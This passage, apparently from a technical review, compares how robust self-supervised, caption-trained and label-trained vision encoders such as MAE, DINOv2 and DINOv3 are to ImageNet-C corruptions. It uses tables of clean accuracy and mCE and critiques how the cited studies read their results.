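Two frequency studies of DINOv3 seem to disagree. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) filtered images before using the encoder to tell real photographs from generated ones. DINOv3 relied mostly on low frequencies, though further tests suggested that the coherent layout of the image mattered more than the low frequencies as such. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed frequencies below 32 cycles per image and trained linear probes on what was left, with 16 examples per class. DINOv3 still averaged 56.1% across 11 datasets, compared with 49.5% for DINOv2. CLIP and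 SigLIP, which were trained on captioned images, averaged 36.7% and 44.7%.

The two studies measure different things. A probe trained on filtered pictures shows how much high-frequency information the features contain, and DINOv3's features contain a lot. The forgery study shows which information matters for that task when the whole picture is available. An encoder can retain fine detail that a classifier trained on clean pictures hardly uses, as in the digit-and-photograph test of Shi and colleagues.

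The loss alone does not determine how sensitive an encoder is to each frequency. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changes the frequency content of the training images during DINOv2 pretraining. The resulting encoder made fewer errors than standard DINOv2 under low-to-mid-frequency corruptions, but was more vulnerable to some mid-to-high-frequency corruptions.

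## The case that masked image modeling is robust after fine-tuning

Park and colleagues found that SimMIM's sensitivity to noise was clearest with a linear probe and that fine-tuning narrowed its gap to MoCo v3. Supporters of MAE and related methods judge them after fine-tuning because that is when they are most accurate. Their case rests mainly on the largest MAE encoders, which have a much lower mCE than label-trained transformers of the same size. Smaller MAE encoders have a higher mCE than their label-trained counterparts.

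### Masking as a kind of damage

He and colleagues describe MAE as a form of denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore a signal from a damaged copy. MAE removes three quarters of an image's patches, which they argue makes the network learn about whole objects and scenes. They did not predict a low corruption error from this, but it is natural to expect that an encoder that can infer a dog from a quarter of its patches will be better able to recognize one when fog or blur hides part of the image.

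Two experiments in "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" give reasons for doubt. In the first, the encoder processes placeholders for the hidden patches, as SimMIM's does. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, which the paper attributes to the difference between pretraining, where most of the input is placeholders, and normal use, where there are none. MAE's encoder avoids this problem, but noise creates a similar mismatch because it leaves no patch clean.

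The second experiment changed what the decoder predicts. When He and colleagues kept only the 96 strongest components of each patch, which drops most of its fine detail, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 84.9% to 84.6%. When they rescaled the pixels of each patch to a common mean and spread, which strengthens local contrast, accuracy rose to 85.4%. They concluded that high frequencies are useful to MAE, and much of the noise in ImageNet-C is also high-frequency.

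### ImageNet-C error by model size

Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned MAE encoders of three sizes on ordinary ImageNet images and tested them on ImageNet-C without further training. They also trained transformers of the same sizes from scratch with labels. ViT-B has 86 million parameters, ViT-L 304 million and ViT-H 632 million.

| Model | Clean accuracy, MAE (%) | Clean accuracy, supervised (%) | mCE, MAE | mCE, supervised |
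|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.6 | 82.3 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| ViT-L | 85.9 | 82.6 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| ViT-H | 86.9 | 83.1 | 33.8 | 41.3 |
| ViT-H, 448-pixel pictures | 87.8 | – | 36.8 | – |

At ViT-B, MAE is more accurate than supervised training on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones. The two have about the same mCE at ViT-L, and MAE is 7.5 points better at ViT-H. He et al. write that supervised training performs much worse on their robustness tests, which is true at ViT-H but not at ViT-B. At ViT-B, the supervised network also did slightly better on sketches and artistic renditions of objects, and MAE led only on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs.

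MAE and the supervised network tie on mCE at ViT-L, but MAE loses more accuracy under corruption because it starts from a higher clean accuracy. AlexNet's error averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions, so multiplying a model's mCE by 0.789 gives a rough estimate of its unnormalized error on corrupted images. (For Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, the estimate is within a point of the true value.) By this estimate, corruption raises error by about 24 points for MAE and 18 for the supervised network at ViT-B, and by 19 and 16 at ViT-L. MAE loses less only at ViT-H, about 14 points against 16.

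Fine-tuning on larger, 448-pixel images improved ViT-H's accuracy on clean images and on the other three robustness sets, but raised its mCE on ImageNet-C from 33.8 to 36.8. Kaiming He and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. One likely reason is that the standard ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide, so a model fine-tuned on sharper images is tested on enlarged copies that contain no extra detail.

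### Other tests of ViT-B

More than one laboratory has found that MAE performs weakly at ViT-B. *MultiMAE* (2022), which introduced a variant of MAE that also reconstructs depth and segmentation maps, compared five fine-tuned ViT-B models on ImageNet-C.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 83.1 | 45.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8 | 46.2 |
| MAE with depth and segmentation maps | 83.3 | 49.1 |
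| None (supervised training) | 81.8 | 49.7 |
| MAE | 83.3 | 51.6 |

DINO and MAE differ by only 0.2 points in clean accuracy, so comparing their mCE is close to a comparison at matched accuracy. DINO, the joint-embedding method, is better by 6.1, which agrees with the ranking that Park and colleagues found for band-limited noise. Augmentation may explain the gap, since DINO and MoCo v3 were pretrained on recolored and blurred views and MAE was not. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023), which studies deliberate attacks, also suggests augmentation as the reason for MoCo v3's advantage, and links MAE's weakness to its dependence on medium and high frequencies.

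The two supervised ViT-B networks have similar clean accuracies, 82.3% and 81.8%, but different mCE values, 45.8 and 49.7. MAE's mCE hardly changes between the two studies (51.7 and 51.6). MAE therefore trails by 5.9 or 1.9, depending on which supervised network is the baseline.

Averages over several test sets can hide this weakness. *SupMAE* (2022), which adds labels to MAE's pretraining, averages results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, sketches and renditions, using 100 minus the mCE for ImageNet-C. MAE scores 41.8% and the supervised DeiT 39.4%, so MAE appears more robust, but the average doesn't show whether it handles corruptions better. By the same calculation, the supervised ViT-B of He and colleagues scores 41.6%, almost the same as MAE, though it does better than MAE on corruptions and worse on ImageNet-A.

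### Masked frequency modeling

If an encoder can learn from pictures with missing patches, it might learn as well from pictures with missing frequencies, which look much more like the blurred images in ImageNet-C. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, tested this idea. Their method, MFM, starts with the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(x)$ of a picture $x$, which describes the picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies lie at the center of the transformed picture, and a mask $M$ is 1 inside a circle around the center and 0 outside it. This splits the picture into two parts:

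$$x_{\mathrm{low}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(x) \odot M), \qquad x_{\mathrm{high}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(x) \odot (1 - M))$$

The first is a blurred picture with its colors and broad shading, the second a gray one that consists mostly of outlines. For each training picture, MFM chooses one of the two at random and gives it to the encoder. A single linear layer turns the encoder's output into a predicted picture $\hat{x}$, and the loss compares its Fourier transform with that of the original,

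$$L = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(u,v) \in \Omega} \left| \mathcal{F}(\hat{x})(u,v) - \mathcal{F}(x)(u,v) \right|$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of frequencies that the filter removed. A blurred picture therefore requires the network to predict fine detail, and a picture of outlines requires it to predict colors and shading.

The best radius for the circle separating low from high frequencies was 16. In an image 224 pixels wide, keeping only the frequencies inside that circle removes all waves shorter than 14 pixels and leaves about 1.6% of the Fourier coefficients. After fine-tuning, ViT-B reached 82.4% accuracy when pretraining always removed high frequencies, 82.3% when it always removed low ones, and 83.1% when it randomly removed one or the other. It reached only 76.5% when pretrained to reconstruct images with nothing removed.

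MFM degrades each patch, as blur or fog would, whereas MAE removes some patches completely. MFM also works with convolutional networks, because the encoder receives a full image.

Xie and colleagues then replaced the filter with three standard image-restoration tasks and kept the rest of the training the same. In super-resolution, the network receives a picture shrunk by a factor of eight and enlarged again. In deblurring, it receives a picture with Gaussian blur, and in denoising, a picture with Gaussian noise. They pretrained for 300 epochs, fine-tuned for 100, and tested on ImageNet-C. Their masked-patch baseline was MAE for ViT-B and SimMIM for ResNet-50.

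| Pretraining task | ViT-B clean accuracy (%) | ViT-B mCE | ResNet-50 clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training) | 81.8 | 48.5 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Masked patches | 82.9 | 52.3 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Deblurring | 81.7 | 49.2 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| Denoising | 82.7 | 47.8 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| Masked frequencies | 83.1 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 74.2 |

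Xie and colleagues conclude that models pretrained with restoration tasks or MFM are generally more robust than models pretrained by masking patches. For ViT-B, all four methods have a lower mCE than MAE, by 3.1 to 6.0 points. For ResNet-50, three of the four do better than SimMIM, and denoising does worse.

The advantage over supervised training is smaller. On ViT-B, MFM lowers the mCE by 1.0, but it is also 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. By the rough conversion used above, its accuracy drops about 21 points from clean to corrupted images, compared with about 20 for the supervised network. Super-resolution has the best mCE on both ViT-B and ResNet-50, and its clean accuracies are close to the supervised ones, so its results are stronger evidence of robustness than MFM's.

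Augmentation could explain part of these gains. Super-resolution trains the encoder on enlarged low-resolution images, which are nearly the same as the pixelation corruption, and deblurring trains it on blur similar to defocus blur. Gaussian noise is itself one of the 15 test corruptions, so the benchmark's rules require the denoising result to disclose its use in training. But if resemblance alone determined the gains, denoising should have helped most, since three of the 15 corruptions are noise, and it instead raised the mCE of ResNet-50. Xie and colleagues report only the average over corruptions, so denoising may have helped on noise and hurt on fog or contrast, as training with Gaussian noise has done in supervised networks.

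The comparison between patches and frequencies is also indirect, because MAE differs from MFM in its decoder, loss and input as well as in what it hides. Xie and colleagues built a version of MFM that masks patches instead of frequencies, and it reached 82.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 83.1% for MFM. An ImageNet-C score for that version would show whether hiding patches raises the corruption error.

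### Correlational Image Modeling

In *Correlational Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Li, Xie and Loy (2023) trained a model to locate pieces of a picture instead of predicting missing content. Their method, CIM, crops six small pieces from a picture, varies their size and shape, rotates each by up to 45 degrees, and may recolor or blur them. One encoder processes the pieces, and a slowly updated copy of it, like the teacher in DINO, processes the whole picture. A small decoder then marks where each piece came from. The correct answer for each piece is a map with ones inside the cropped region and zeros outside, so training needs no human labels.

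CIM's fine-tuned ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 83.1% and an mCE of 49.3. That mCE is better than MAE's (52.3) but slightly worse than that of supervised training (48.5). The ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 78.6% and an mCE of 73.5, compared with 77.0 for both SimMIM and supervised training. Li and colleagues state that CIM consistently outperforms leading self-supervised methods in robustness, but they compared its robustness with only two such methods, MAE and SimMIM. *MultiMAE* reports mCEs for DINO and MoCo v3 that are three to four points lower (better) than CIM's on ViT-B, although scores from different groups are only roughly comparable.

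CIM learns from a single image, as MAE does, but it compares features and can use the color changes and blur of the joint-embedding methods, so it belongs to neither family. Adding these alterations raised clean accuracy only slightly, from 89.97% to 90.12% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They could have a larger effect on corrupted images, as they did on the shape bias of supervised networks.

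### MAE's features under blur

The mCE measures how often a network fails, but not what happens inside it. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) measures how far corruption moves the features of a fine-tuned MAE. The study took 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, blurred them at ten levels and compared the average patch feature of each blurred image with that of the clean original. The table gives the mean cosine similarity at five of these levels. A similarity of 1 means the two feature vectors point in the same direction. The kernel is the square of pixels that the blur averages over.

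| Blur level | Kernel width (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 89.8 | 0.966 |
| 4 | 5 | 87.4 | 0.907 |
| 5 | 7 | 82.6 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 7 | 81.2 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 11 | 80.8 | 0.790 |

Accuracy fell by nine points from the weakest blur to the strongest, and the study interprets the modest decline in both columns as a sign of robust features. However, it did not test a supervised network under the same blur. A transformer trained with labels might have had equally stable features, so the results cannot show that MAE's pretraining is the reason.

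High similarity also does not guarantee a correct answer. Ignoring constant terms, a linear classifier scores class $a$ above class $b$ when $(w_a - w_b)^\top z$ is positive, where $z$ is the feature vector and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the class weights. Only movement along $w_a - w_b$ can change which class scores higher, while cosine similarity counts movement in all 768 dimensions of the feature vector. A similarity of 0.966 corresponds to a turn of 15 degrees, and 0.790 to a turn of 38 degrees. If the features of a clean terrier picture lie only 10 degrees from the boundary with another breed, a turn of 15 degrees toward that boundary causes a mistake. A balloon picture whose features lie 60 degrees from any boundary keeps its label after a turn of 38 degrees in any direction. An encoder that gave every picture the same features would have a similarity of 1 but be useless for classification.

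The table shows a mild mismatch between drops in similarity and drops in accuracy. From level 4 to level 5, similarity fell by only 0.023, but accuracy fell by almost five points. From level 8 to level 10, similarity fell by 0.062, but accuracy fell by less than half a point.

The averages also combine two very different groups. At the strongest blur, similarity was about 0.915 for the pictures that the network still classified correctly and about 0.289 for the rest, which were roughly a fifth of the total. The overall mean of 0.790 is typical of neither group. Within one network, then, a large change in features is a good warning of an error. But a second network with a higher average similarity wouldn't necessarily make fewer errors, because the distance to the nearest decision boundary differs between networks.

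The study also removed the patches that contributed most to the network's decision, a test much closer to MAE's pretraining. Accuracy stayed high until more than half of the patches were gone, and was still 60.8% with 90% removed. On ImageNet-C, accuracy stayed above 75% for many corruptions, including the weather types, defocus blur and JPEG compression, but fell more steeply under noise. These accuracies look too high for the full benchmark, since an mCE of 51.7 corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly 59%. They may come from the ten selected classes, which are easier than ImageNet as a whole, or from the milder severities. The order of the corruptions is more informative. MAE withstands missing patches well but noise badly, which is expected if it learned to do without some patches but to rely on fine detail in the rest.

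### Labels and augmentation in fine-tuning

All the models in these comparisons were fine-tuned on labeled images with strong augmentation. He and colleagues pretrained MAE with only crops and flips, but during fine-tuning they randomly changed color, contrast and geometry, blended pairs of images, and pasted parts of one image into another. The fine-tuned model's robustness to contrast changes or fog could therefore come mostly from fine-tuning.

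The supervised networks trained with the same kinds of augmentation as MAE, so MAE did not benefit from greater variety. It also trained on augmented, labeled images for less time. The supervised ViT-B did so for 300 epochs and the MAE encoder for only 100. At the two larger sizes, the figures were 200 and 50. MAE's higher mCE at ViT-B might therefore reflect less training with augmentation rather than a defect of masking. The supervised networks also used a running average of their weights, which raised the clean accuracy of ViT-H from 80.9% to 83.1% and may have affected corruption error as well.

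To isolate the effect of pretraining, one would compare a fine-tuned pretrained network with one trained from scratch, using the same recipe and number of labeled epochs for both. The ResNet-50 results of Xie and colleagues come close to this, since their supervised baseline and pretrained networks all had 100 labeled epochs with much the same recipe, apart from the optimizer. Super-resolution pretraining lowered the mCE from 77.0 to 73.6 while clean accuracy stayed almost the same (78.1% and 77.9%). This is good evidence that pretraining without labels can improve robustness even after fine-tuning. But SimMIM, the only method in that comparison that masks patches, had the same mCE as the network without pretraining.

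For MAE itself, the best evidence is the trend with model size. The supervised ViT-H had four times as many labeled epochs as the MAE version and still had a much higher mCE, so pretraining must have contributed to MAE's result, though perhaps only by making the network more accurate overall. From ViT-B to ViT-H, the supervised networks improved by less than one point on clean images, which He and colleagues link to overfitting, and none came within three points of the MAE ViT-H. Comparing robustness at equal accuracy would require a supervised network that also reaches about 87% on clean images, which usually takes more labeled data than standard ImageNet contains.

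## Large label-free models compared with labeled and captioned ones at equal accuracy

DINOv2 and DINOv3 reach 87% to 88% accuracy on clean ImageNet with a linear probe on a frozen encoder. Unlike MAE's scores, theirs therefore don't depend on labeled fine-tuning with heavy augmentation. Encoders trained on captioned pictures score about the same under the same procedure, so one can compare corruption errors at nearly equal clean accuracy. Encoders trained on class labels also reach this accuracy and are the relevant comparison for the main question, but neither the DINOv2 nor the DINOv3 paper gives an ImageNet-C figure for them.

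### Self-distillation and masked prediction in DINOv2

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained one network with self-distillation and masked image modeling at the same time. The image-level loss is DINO's, in which the student matches the teacher's output for another crop of the same picture. The patch-level loss comes from iBOT, a method from 2021. It replaces some patches of the student's crop with placeholders, while the teacher receives the complete crop. For each hidden patch the student has to predict the teacher's distribution:

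$$L_{\mathrm{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \sum_{k} P_t(i)^{(k)} \log P_s(i)^{(k)}$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches and $P_t(i)$ and $P_s(i)$ are the teacher's and student's distributions for patch $i$. MAE's target is pixels, so its loss rewards getting fine detail right. Here the target is a feature, and the student has to reproduce fine detail only as far as the teacher's features represent it. Without the patch loss, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%, but the score for labeling every pixel of a scene fell from 47.1 to 44.2.

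A third term, called KoLeo, spreads the features of a batch apart:

$$L_{\mathrm{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \min_{j \neq i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

An image adds 2.3 to the sum if its nearest neighbor in feature space is 0.1 away, and nothing if that neighbor is 1 away. Zhong and colleagues found that rewarding spread made a supervised network more accurate under distortion, so this term might contribute to DINOv2's robustness. When Oquab and colleagues added it, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by 2.2 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, but they did not test its effect on ImageNet-C.

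The team automatically selected 142 million pictures for pretraining. They started with 1.2 billion pictures from crawled web pages and removed near-duplicates, including copies of test pictures. They then used an encoder trained without labels to compute features for every picture. For each picture in a group of existing collections, they retrieved the closest web pictures, typically four. For small collections, they instead drew from the cluster of web pictures around each picture. Nobody labeled pictures during this process, and the training loss used no labels. However, the existing collections included ImageNet and ImageNet-22k, which people had put together class by class, so human choices about which objects matter still shaped the data.

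The largest DINOv2 encoder, ViT-g, has 1.1 billion parameters. The smaller ones learned by matching its output, with ViT-g as a fixed teacher.

### Scale and Gram anchoring in DINOv3

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) kept the three losses and enlarged nearly everything else. Their main encoder has 6.7 billion parameters. They used clustering to choose 1.7 billion pictures from about 17 billion on Instagram, aiming to cover as many visual concepts as possible. They added public datasets and pictures retrieved by DINOv2's method. One batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet pictures, without their labels. Training ran for a million steps with 4,096 pictures per batch, so these ImageNet batches amount to roughly 320 passes through the dataset.

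Such long training damaged the patch features. Classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the network got worse at labeling pixels, because patches with nothing in common had begun to look alike in feature space. The remedy, Gram anchoring, ties the student to an earlier and better-behaved version of the network:

$$L_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

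Each row of $X_S$ is the student's feature vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the earlier network's vectors. The products therefore contain the cosine similarity of every pair of patches in the image. The student's features can change as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier network's. In the best variant, the pixel-labeling score rose from 50.3 to 55.7 while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%, so Gram anchoring probably isn't a source of DINOv3's strength in classification. In a short final phase, the network trained on crops of 512 and 768 pixels.

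### Linear probes on label-free and caption-trained encoders

Siméoni and colleagues compared encoders by training a linear probe on each one with clean ImageNet images and testing it on ImageNet-C. According to their appendix, the ImageNet-C scores are mCE, not plain error rates. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated as the mCE times 0.789 (as for MAE) minus the clean error.

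Web-DINO applies DINOv2's approach to a network with 7 billion parameters and trains it on uncurated data. Franca uses only openly available datasets. The other four encoders learned from images paired with text. PEcore, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP learned to match images to captions, as CLIP did, and AIMv2 learned to predict pixels and text together.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Estimated rise in error (points) |
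|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 88.4 | 19.6 | 4 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 87.3 | 24.1 | 6 |
| Web-DINO | Pictures | 85.9 | 31.2 | 11 |
| Franca | Pictures | 84.8 | 40.0 | 16 |
| PEcore | Pictures and text | 89.3 | 22.7 | 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Pictures and text | 89.1 | 30.0 | 13 |
| AIMv2 | Pictures and text | 87.9 | 29.5 | 11 |
| EVA-CLIP | Pictures and text | 87.9 | 33.0 | 14 |

SigLIP 2 is 0.7 points more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but DINOv3's mCE is 10.4 lower. DINOv2 is 0.6 points less accurate than AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP on clean images, but its mCE is lower by 5.4 and 8.9, respectively. In each of these pairs, the label-free encoder has lower error on corrupted images and a smaller increase in error from clean to corrupted images. The mCE gap between DINOv3 and PEcore is smaller, at 3.1, and their clean accuracy differs by 0.9 points.

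Encoders trained on the same kind of data also differ widely in robustness. PEcore and SigLIP 2 are within 0.2 points on clean images, but their mCEs are 7.3 apart. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have the same clean accuracy and differ by 3.5 mCE. DINOv3's lead over PEcore is smaller than the gap between two caption-trained encoders of equal accuracy and could come from any of the many differences between their training recipes, though its lead over SigLIP 2 is harder to dismiss.

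The label-free encoders vary even more. Franca and DINOv2 are both ViT-g networks with the same patch size, and Siméoni and colleagues tested them at the same resolution. Franca is only 2.5 points less accurate on clean images, but its mCE is 15.9 higher, and it has the largest estimated rise in the table. Training without labels or captions is evidently not enough to make an encoder robust.

### The missing figures for class labels

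A caption can mention a beagle, a sofa and the afternoon light in the same image, while an ImageNet label names one of 1,000 classes. If training on class labels makes a network ignore everything except what separates the classes, training on captions should do so less. A label-free model's lead over caption-trained encoders therefore doesn't show that it would also lead label-trained ones.

Siméoni and colleagues list three vision transformers that learned from class labels, the largest with 22 billion parameters. All three trained on JFT, a private collection of several billion labeled images, and reached 89.0% to 89.5% on clean ImageNet. Their scores come from other research that used a slightly different procedure. DINOv3 has the best corruption score in the table, but the table has no ImageNet-C scores for these three models, so it doesn't show whether DINOv3 is more robust than they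 are.

Results are mixed on other kinds of shift. The largest supervised transformer leads DINOv3 on artistic renditions (94.3% against 91.1%) but trails it on ImageNet-A (83.8% against 86.9%) and on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds (74.3% against 79.0%). Robustness to these shifts may not carry over to corruptions. DINOv3 also lost less accuracy than label-trained transformers in the 2026 figure-ground study, but that result may not carry over either, because the study changed the textures of objects and added no noise or fog.

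### DINOv2 at 224 pixels

Oquab and colleagues' earlier results allow a rough comparison with models trained on class labels, at lower accuracy. They tested frozen encoders with linear probes on 224-pixel images. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned images. The ImageNet-C scores are presumably mCE, since the later table gives a similar mCE for the same DINOv2 design.

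| Encoder | Architecture | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-H | 76.6 | 61.4 |
| iBOT | ViT-L | 82.3 | 43.9 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-S | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B | 84.5 | 42.7 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L | 86.3 | 31.5 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-g | 86.5 | 28.2 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-G | 86.2 | 45.3 |

DINOv2 ViT-L and OpenCLIP are the most closely matched pair of label-free and caption-trained encoders in either paper. They differed by 0.1 points on clean images, but DINOv2 did better by 13.8 points on ImageNet-C. DINOv2 also did better on ImageNet-A, while OpenCLIP did better on sketches and renditions, where captions such as "a drawing of a dog" may help.

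For models trained with class labels, the nearest available figures come from Kaiming He and colleagues. Their supervised ViT-L had 82.6% clean accuracy and an mCE of 42.3, while the iBOT encoder of the same size had 82.3% and 43.9. The supervised ViT-H from He and colleagues had 83.1% and 41.3. Its mCE was slightly lower than that of the DINOv2 ViT-B, although the DINOv2 model was 1.4 points more accurate on clean images. At this level of accuracy, the label-free encoders have no visible advantage in robustness.

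This comparison is rough, though. The scores come from two groups, which may have processed the images differently. The supervised networks trained every layer on strongly augmented images, while the label-free encoders were frozen. The iBOT encoder had also trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that DINOv2 would lead a good label-trained network as it does OpenCLIP.

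### Input resolution

Siméoni and colleagues tested all their encoders on larger pictures, 448 pixels wide for networks with 14-pixel patches and 512 for those with 16-pixel patches. Both sizes produce a grid of 32 by 32 patches, so each patch covers the same share of the picture for every encoder. This is fairer than using one width in pixels for all of them, but resolution can still affect the results.

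If the team used the standard 224-pixel ImageNet-C files, enlarging them to 448 pixels doubled the width of each grain of noise, which moved the noise to lower frequencies relative to the network's pixel grid. Interpolation also smoothed the noise a little, and each patch covered 7 by 7 pixels of the original file instead of 14 by 14. These changes might help an encoder that is weak against fine grain and hurt one that is weak against coarse disturbances.

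The largest DINOv2 encoder had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 28.2 on ImageNet-C at 224 pixels and 24.1 at 448. The later, 448-pixel test also used a slightly modified encoder and a newly trained probe, which may explain some of the difference. MAE's ViT-H, by contrast, had an mCE three points higher after fine-tuning on 448-pixel images. These shifts of three or four points, which may not be due to resolution alone, are as large as the gap between DINOv3 and PEcore.

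A mismatch between training and test resolution can do far more damage. Siméoni and colleagues trained ConvNeXts, which are recent convolutional networks, to match the output of the large DINOv3 encoder, and compared them with ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet-22k labels. The table shows the results for the large ConvNeXts. ImageNet-ReaL is the ImageNet validation set with corrected labels.

| Test set | Input (pixels) | Supervised ConvNeXt-L (%) | DINOv3 ConvNeXt-L (%) |
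|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ReaL | 256 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 512 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Renditions | 256 | 58.4 | 81.3 |
| Renditions | 512 | 46.6 | 82.4 |
| ObjectNet | 256 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| ObjectNet | 512 | 47.7 | 65.2 |

On ObjectNet, DINOv3 leads the supervised network by 4.3 points at 256 pixels and 17.5 at 512. Most of the larger gap arises because the supervised network handles large inputs poorly, while DINOv3 can use them because it had a training phase on large crops. Any encoder trained only on small images would have been at a disadvantage in the mCE comparison.

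At 256 pixels, the two ConvNeXts are useful to compare because they share an architecture and their clean accuracies differ by only 0.7 points. The supervised one is slightly ahead on clean images but far behind on renditions. The other, however, learned from a teacher with 6.7 billion parameters that had trained on well over a billion images. These results again don't cover noise, blur or weather. Testing both networks on ImageNet-C at 256 pixels would show how training with class labels compares at nearly equal clean accuracy.

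### Training data, model size and augmentation

Oquab and colleagues measured the effect of the pretraining pictures by training the same ViT-g on four collections for the same number of steps.

| Pretraining pictures | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-22k without the ImageNet classes | 85.3 | 70.3 |
| 142 million random web pictures | 83.3 | 59.4 |
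| 142 million curated pictures | 85.8 | 73.9 |

Replacing the curated pictures with random ones, while keeping the same loss function, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ImageNet and 14.5 on ImageNet-A. Training data can therefore greatly affect at least one kind of robustness with little change in clean accuracy. Web-DINO, which was also trained on uncurated pictures, has an mCE 11.6 points higher than that of DINOv3, a model of about the same size. Data may account for much of that gap, although the two models also differ in other ways.

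In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), Goyal, Duval and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 10 billion parameters on a billion public Instagram pictures chosen at random, as part of a project called SEER. They used the SwAV loss, which trains a network to predict the cluster assignment of one view of a picture from another view of it. They tested the model on more than 50 benchmarks and report that it was more robust than supervised models and models trained on ImageNet.

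Goyal and colleagues attribute the model's robustness more to the variety of its training pictures and the size of the network than to the absence of labels. A billion random pictures contain far more kinds of scene than ImageNet, but some kinds are much more common than others, and a small network may learn only the common ones. They found that some of the model's useful properties were much weaker in smaller networks trained on the same pictures. On this account, training without labels helps because nobody could label a billion pictures, and a supervised network trained on the same pictures with labels might be just as robust.

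The two results on random pictures are compatible. ImageNet-A consists of ImageNet classes, which ImageNet-22k and the curated collection cover heavily, so models trained on random pictures are at a disadvantage there. In scene recognition, where that disadvantage is smaller, random pictures did about as well as the curated ones (67.2% against 67.6%). SEER's clean accuracy was also much lower than DINOv2's. Oquab and colleagues list the 10-billion-parameter SEER model at 79.8% with a linear probe, about the same as a small DINO transformer trained on ImageNet alone (79.2%), so it can't be included in a comparison at 87%.

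Within one model family, size can affect robustness even when clean accuracy barely changes. The ViT-L and ViT-g versions of DINOv2 differ by 0.2 points on clean images and by 3.3 points on ImageNet-C, although they use the same data and losses. Size explains little of the difference between families. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, has a higher mCE than AIMv2, which has 3 billion and the same clean accuracy. Both do worse than DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion.

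Augmentation is a possible cause of the differences in all these comparisons. DINO alters each crop separately with color changes, blur and solarization, as Scardecchia describes, and the standard DINOv2 recipe also recolors and blurs each view. Matching images to captions doesn't require a second altered view, so a network trained that way may never have been trained to produce the same features for blurred and sharp versions of an image. The supervised networks matched SimCLR once they were trained on its views, which shows how much augmentation can matter. Scores for each corruption would help test this explanation, because augmentation should improve robustness to blur and contrast changes more than to snow or compression, but the tables for DINOv2 and DINOv3 contain only the average.

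### Comparisons at equal data scale

The most recent comparison that includes models trained on class labels is from 2023 and covers smaller models. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues) tested publicly available encoders in more than 1,500 training runs, on classification, object detection, image retrieval and images that differ in distribution from the training data. The label-free methods were MoCo v3, VICReg, VICRegL, DINO and MAE; DINOv2 was not tested.

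To combine such different tests, they converted each score $x$ to $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all encoders' scores on that test, and then averaged the $z$ values. An encoder with 80% accuracy on a test where the mean is 75% and the standard deviation is 5 points gets a $z$ of 1.

Supervised networks performed best overall. The top three encoders were a ConvNeXt and a SwinV2 (a transformer with local attention), both trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, and a CLIP transformer. The encoders ranked much the same on shifted images as on ordinary ones. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the supervised lead to pretraining data, because most of the label-free encoders were trained only on the much smaller standard ImageNet. Among encoders with similar amounts of pretraining data, the label-free ones did better.

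This last result is the most favorable to training without labels, but it is only indirect evidence about corruption. The shifted test sets were ImageNet-A, a newer ImageNet test set, renditions, sketches, and real photographs for models trained on computer-generated images. None of them adds noise, blur or weather effects to pictures. The $z$ scores also measure accuracy on the shifted pictures, not the loss from clean to shifted, so an encoder can rank high simply by being accurate overall. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that even at equal data scale, public models can't be compared precisely like for like, because their makers used different datasets and architectures and tuned them to different degrees.

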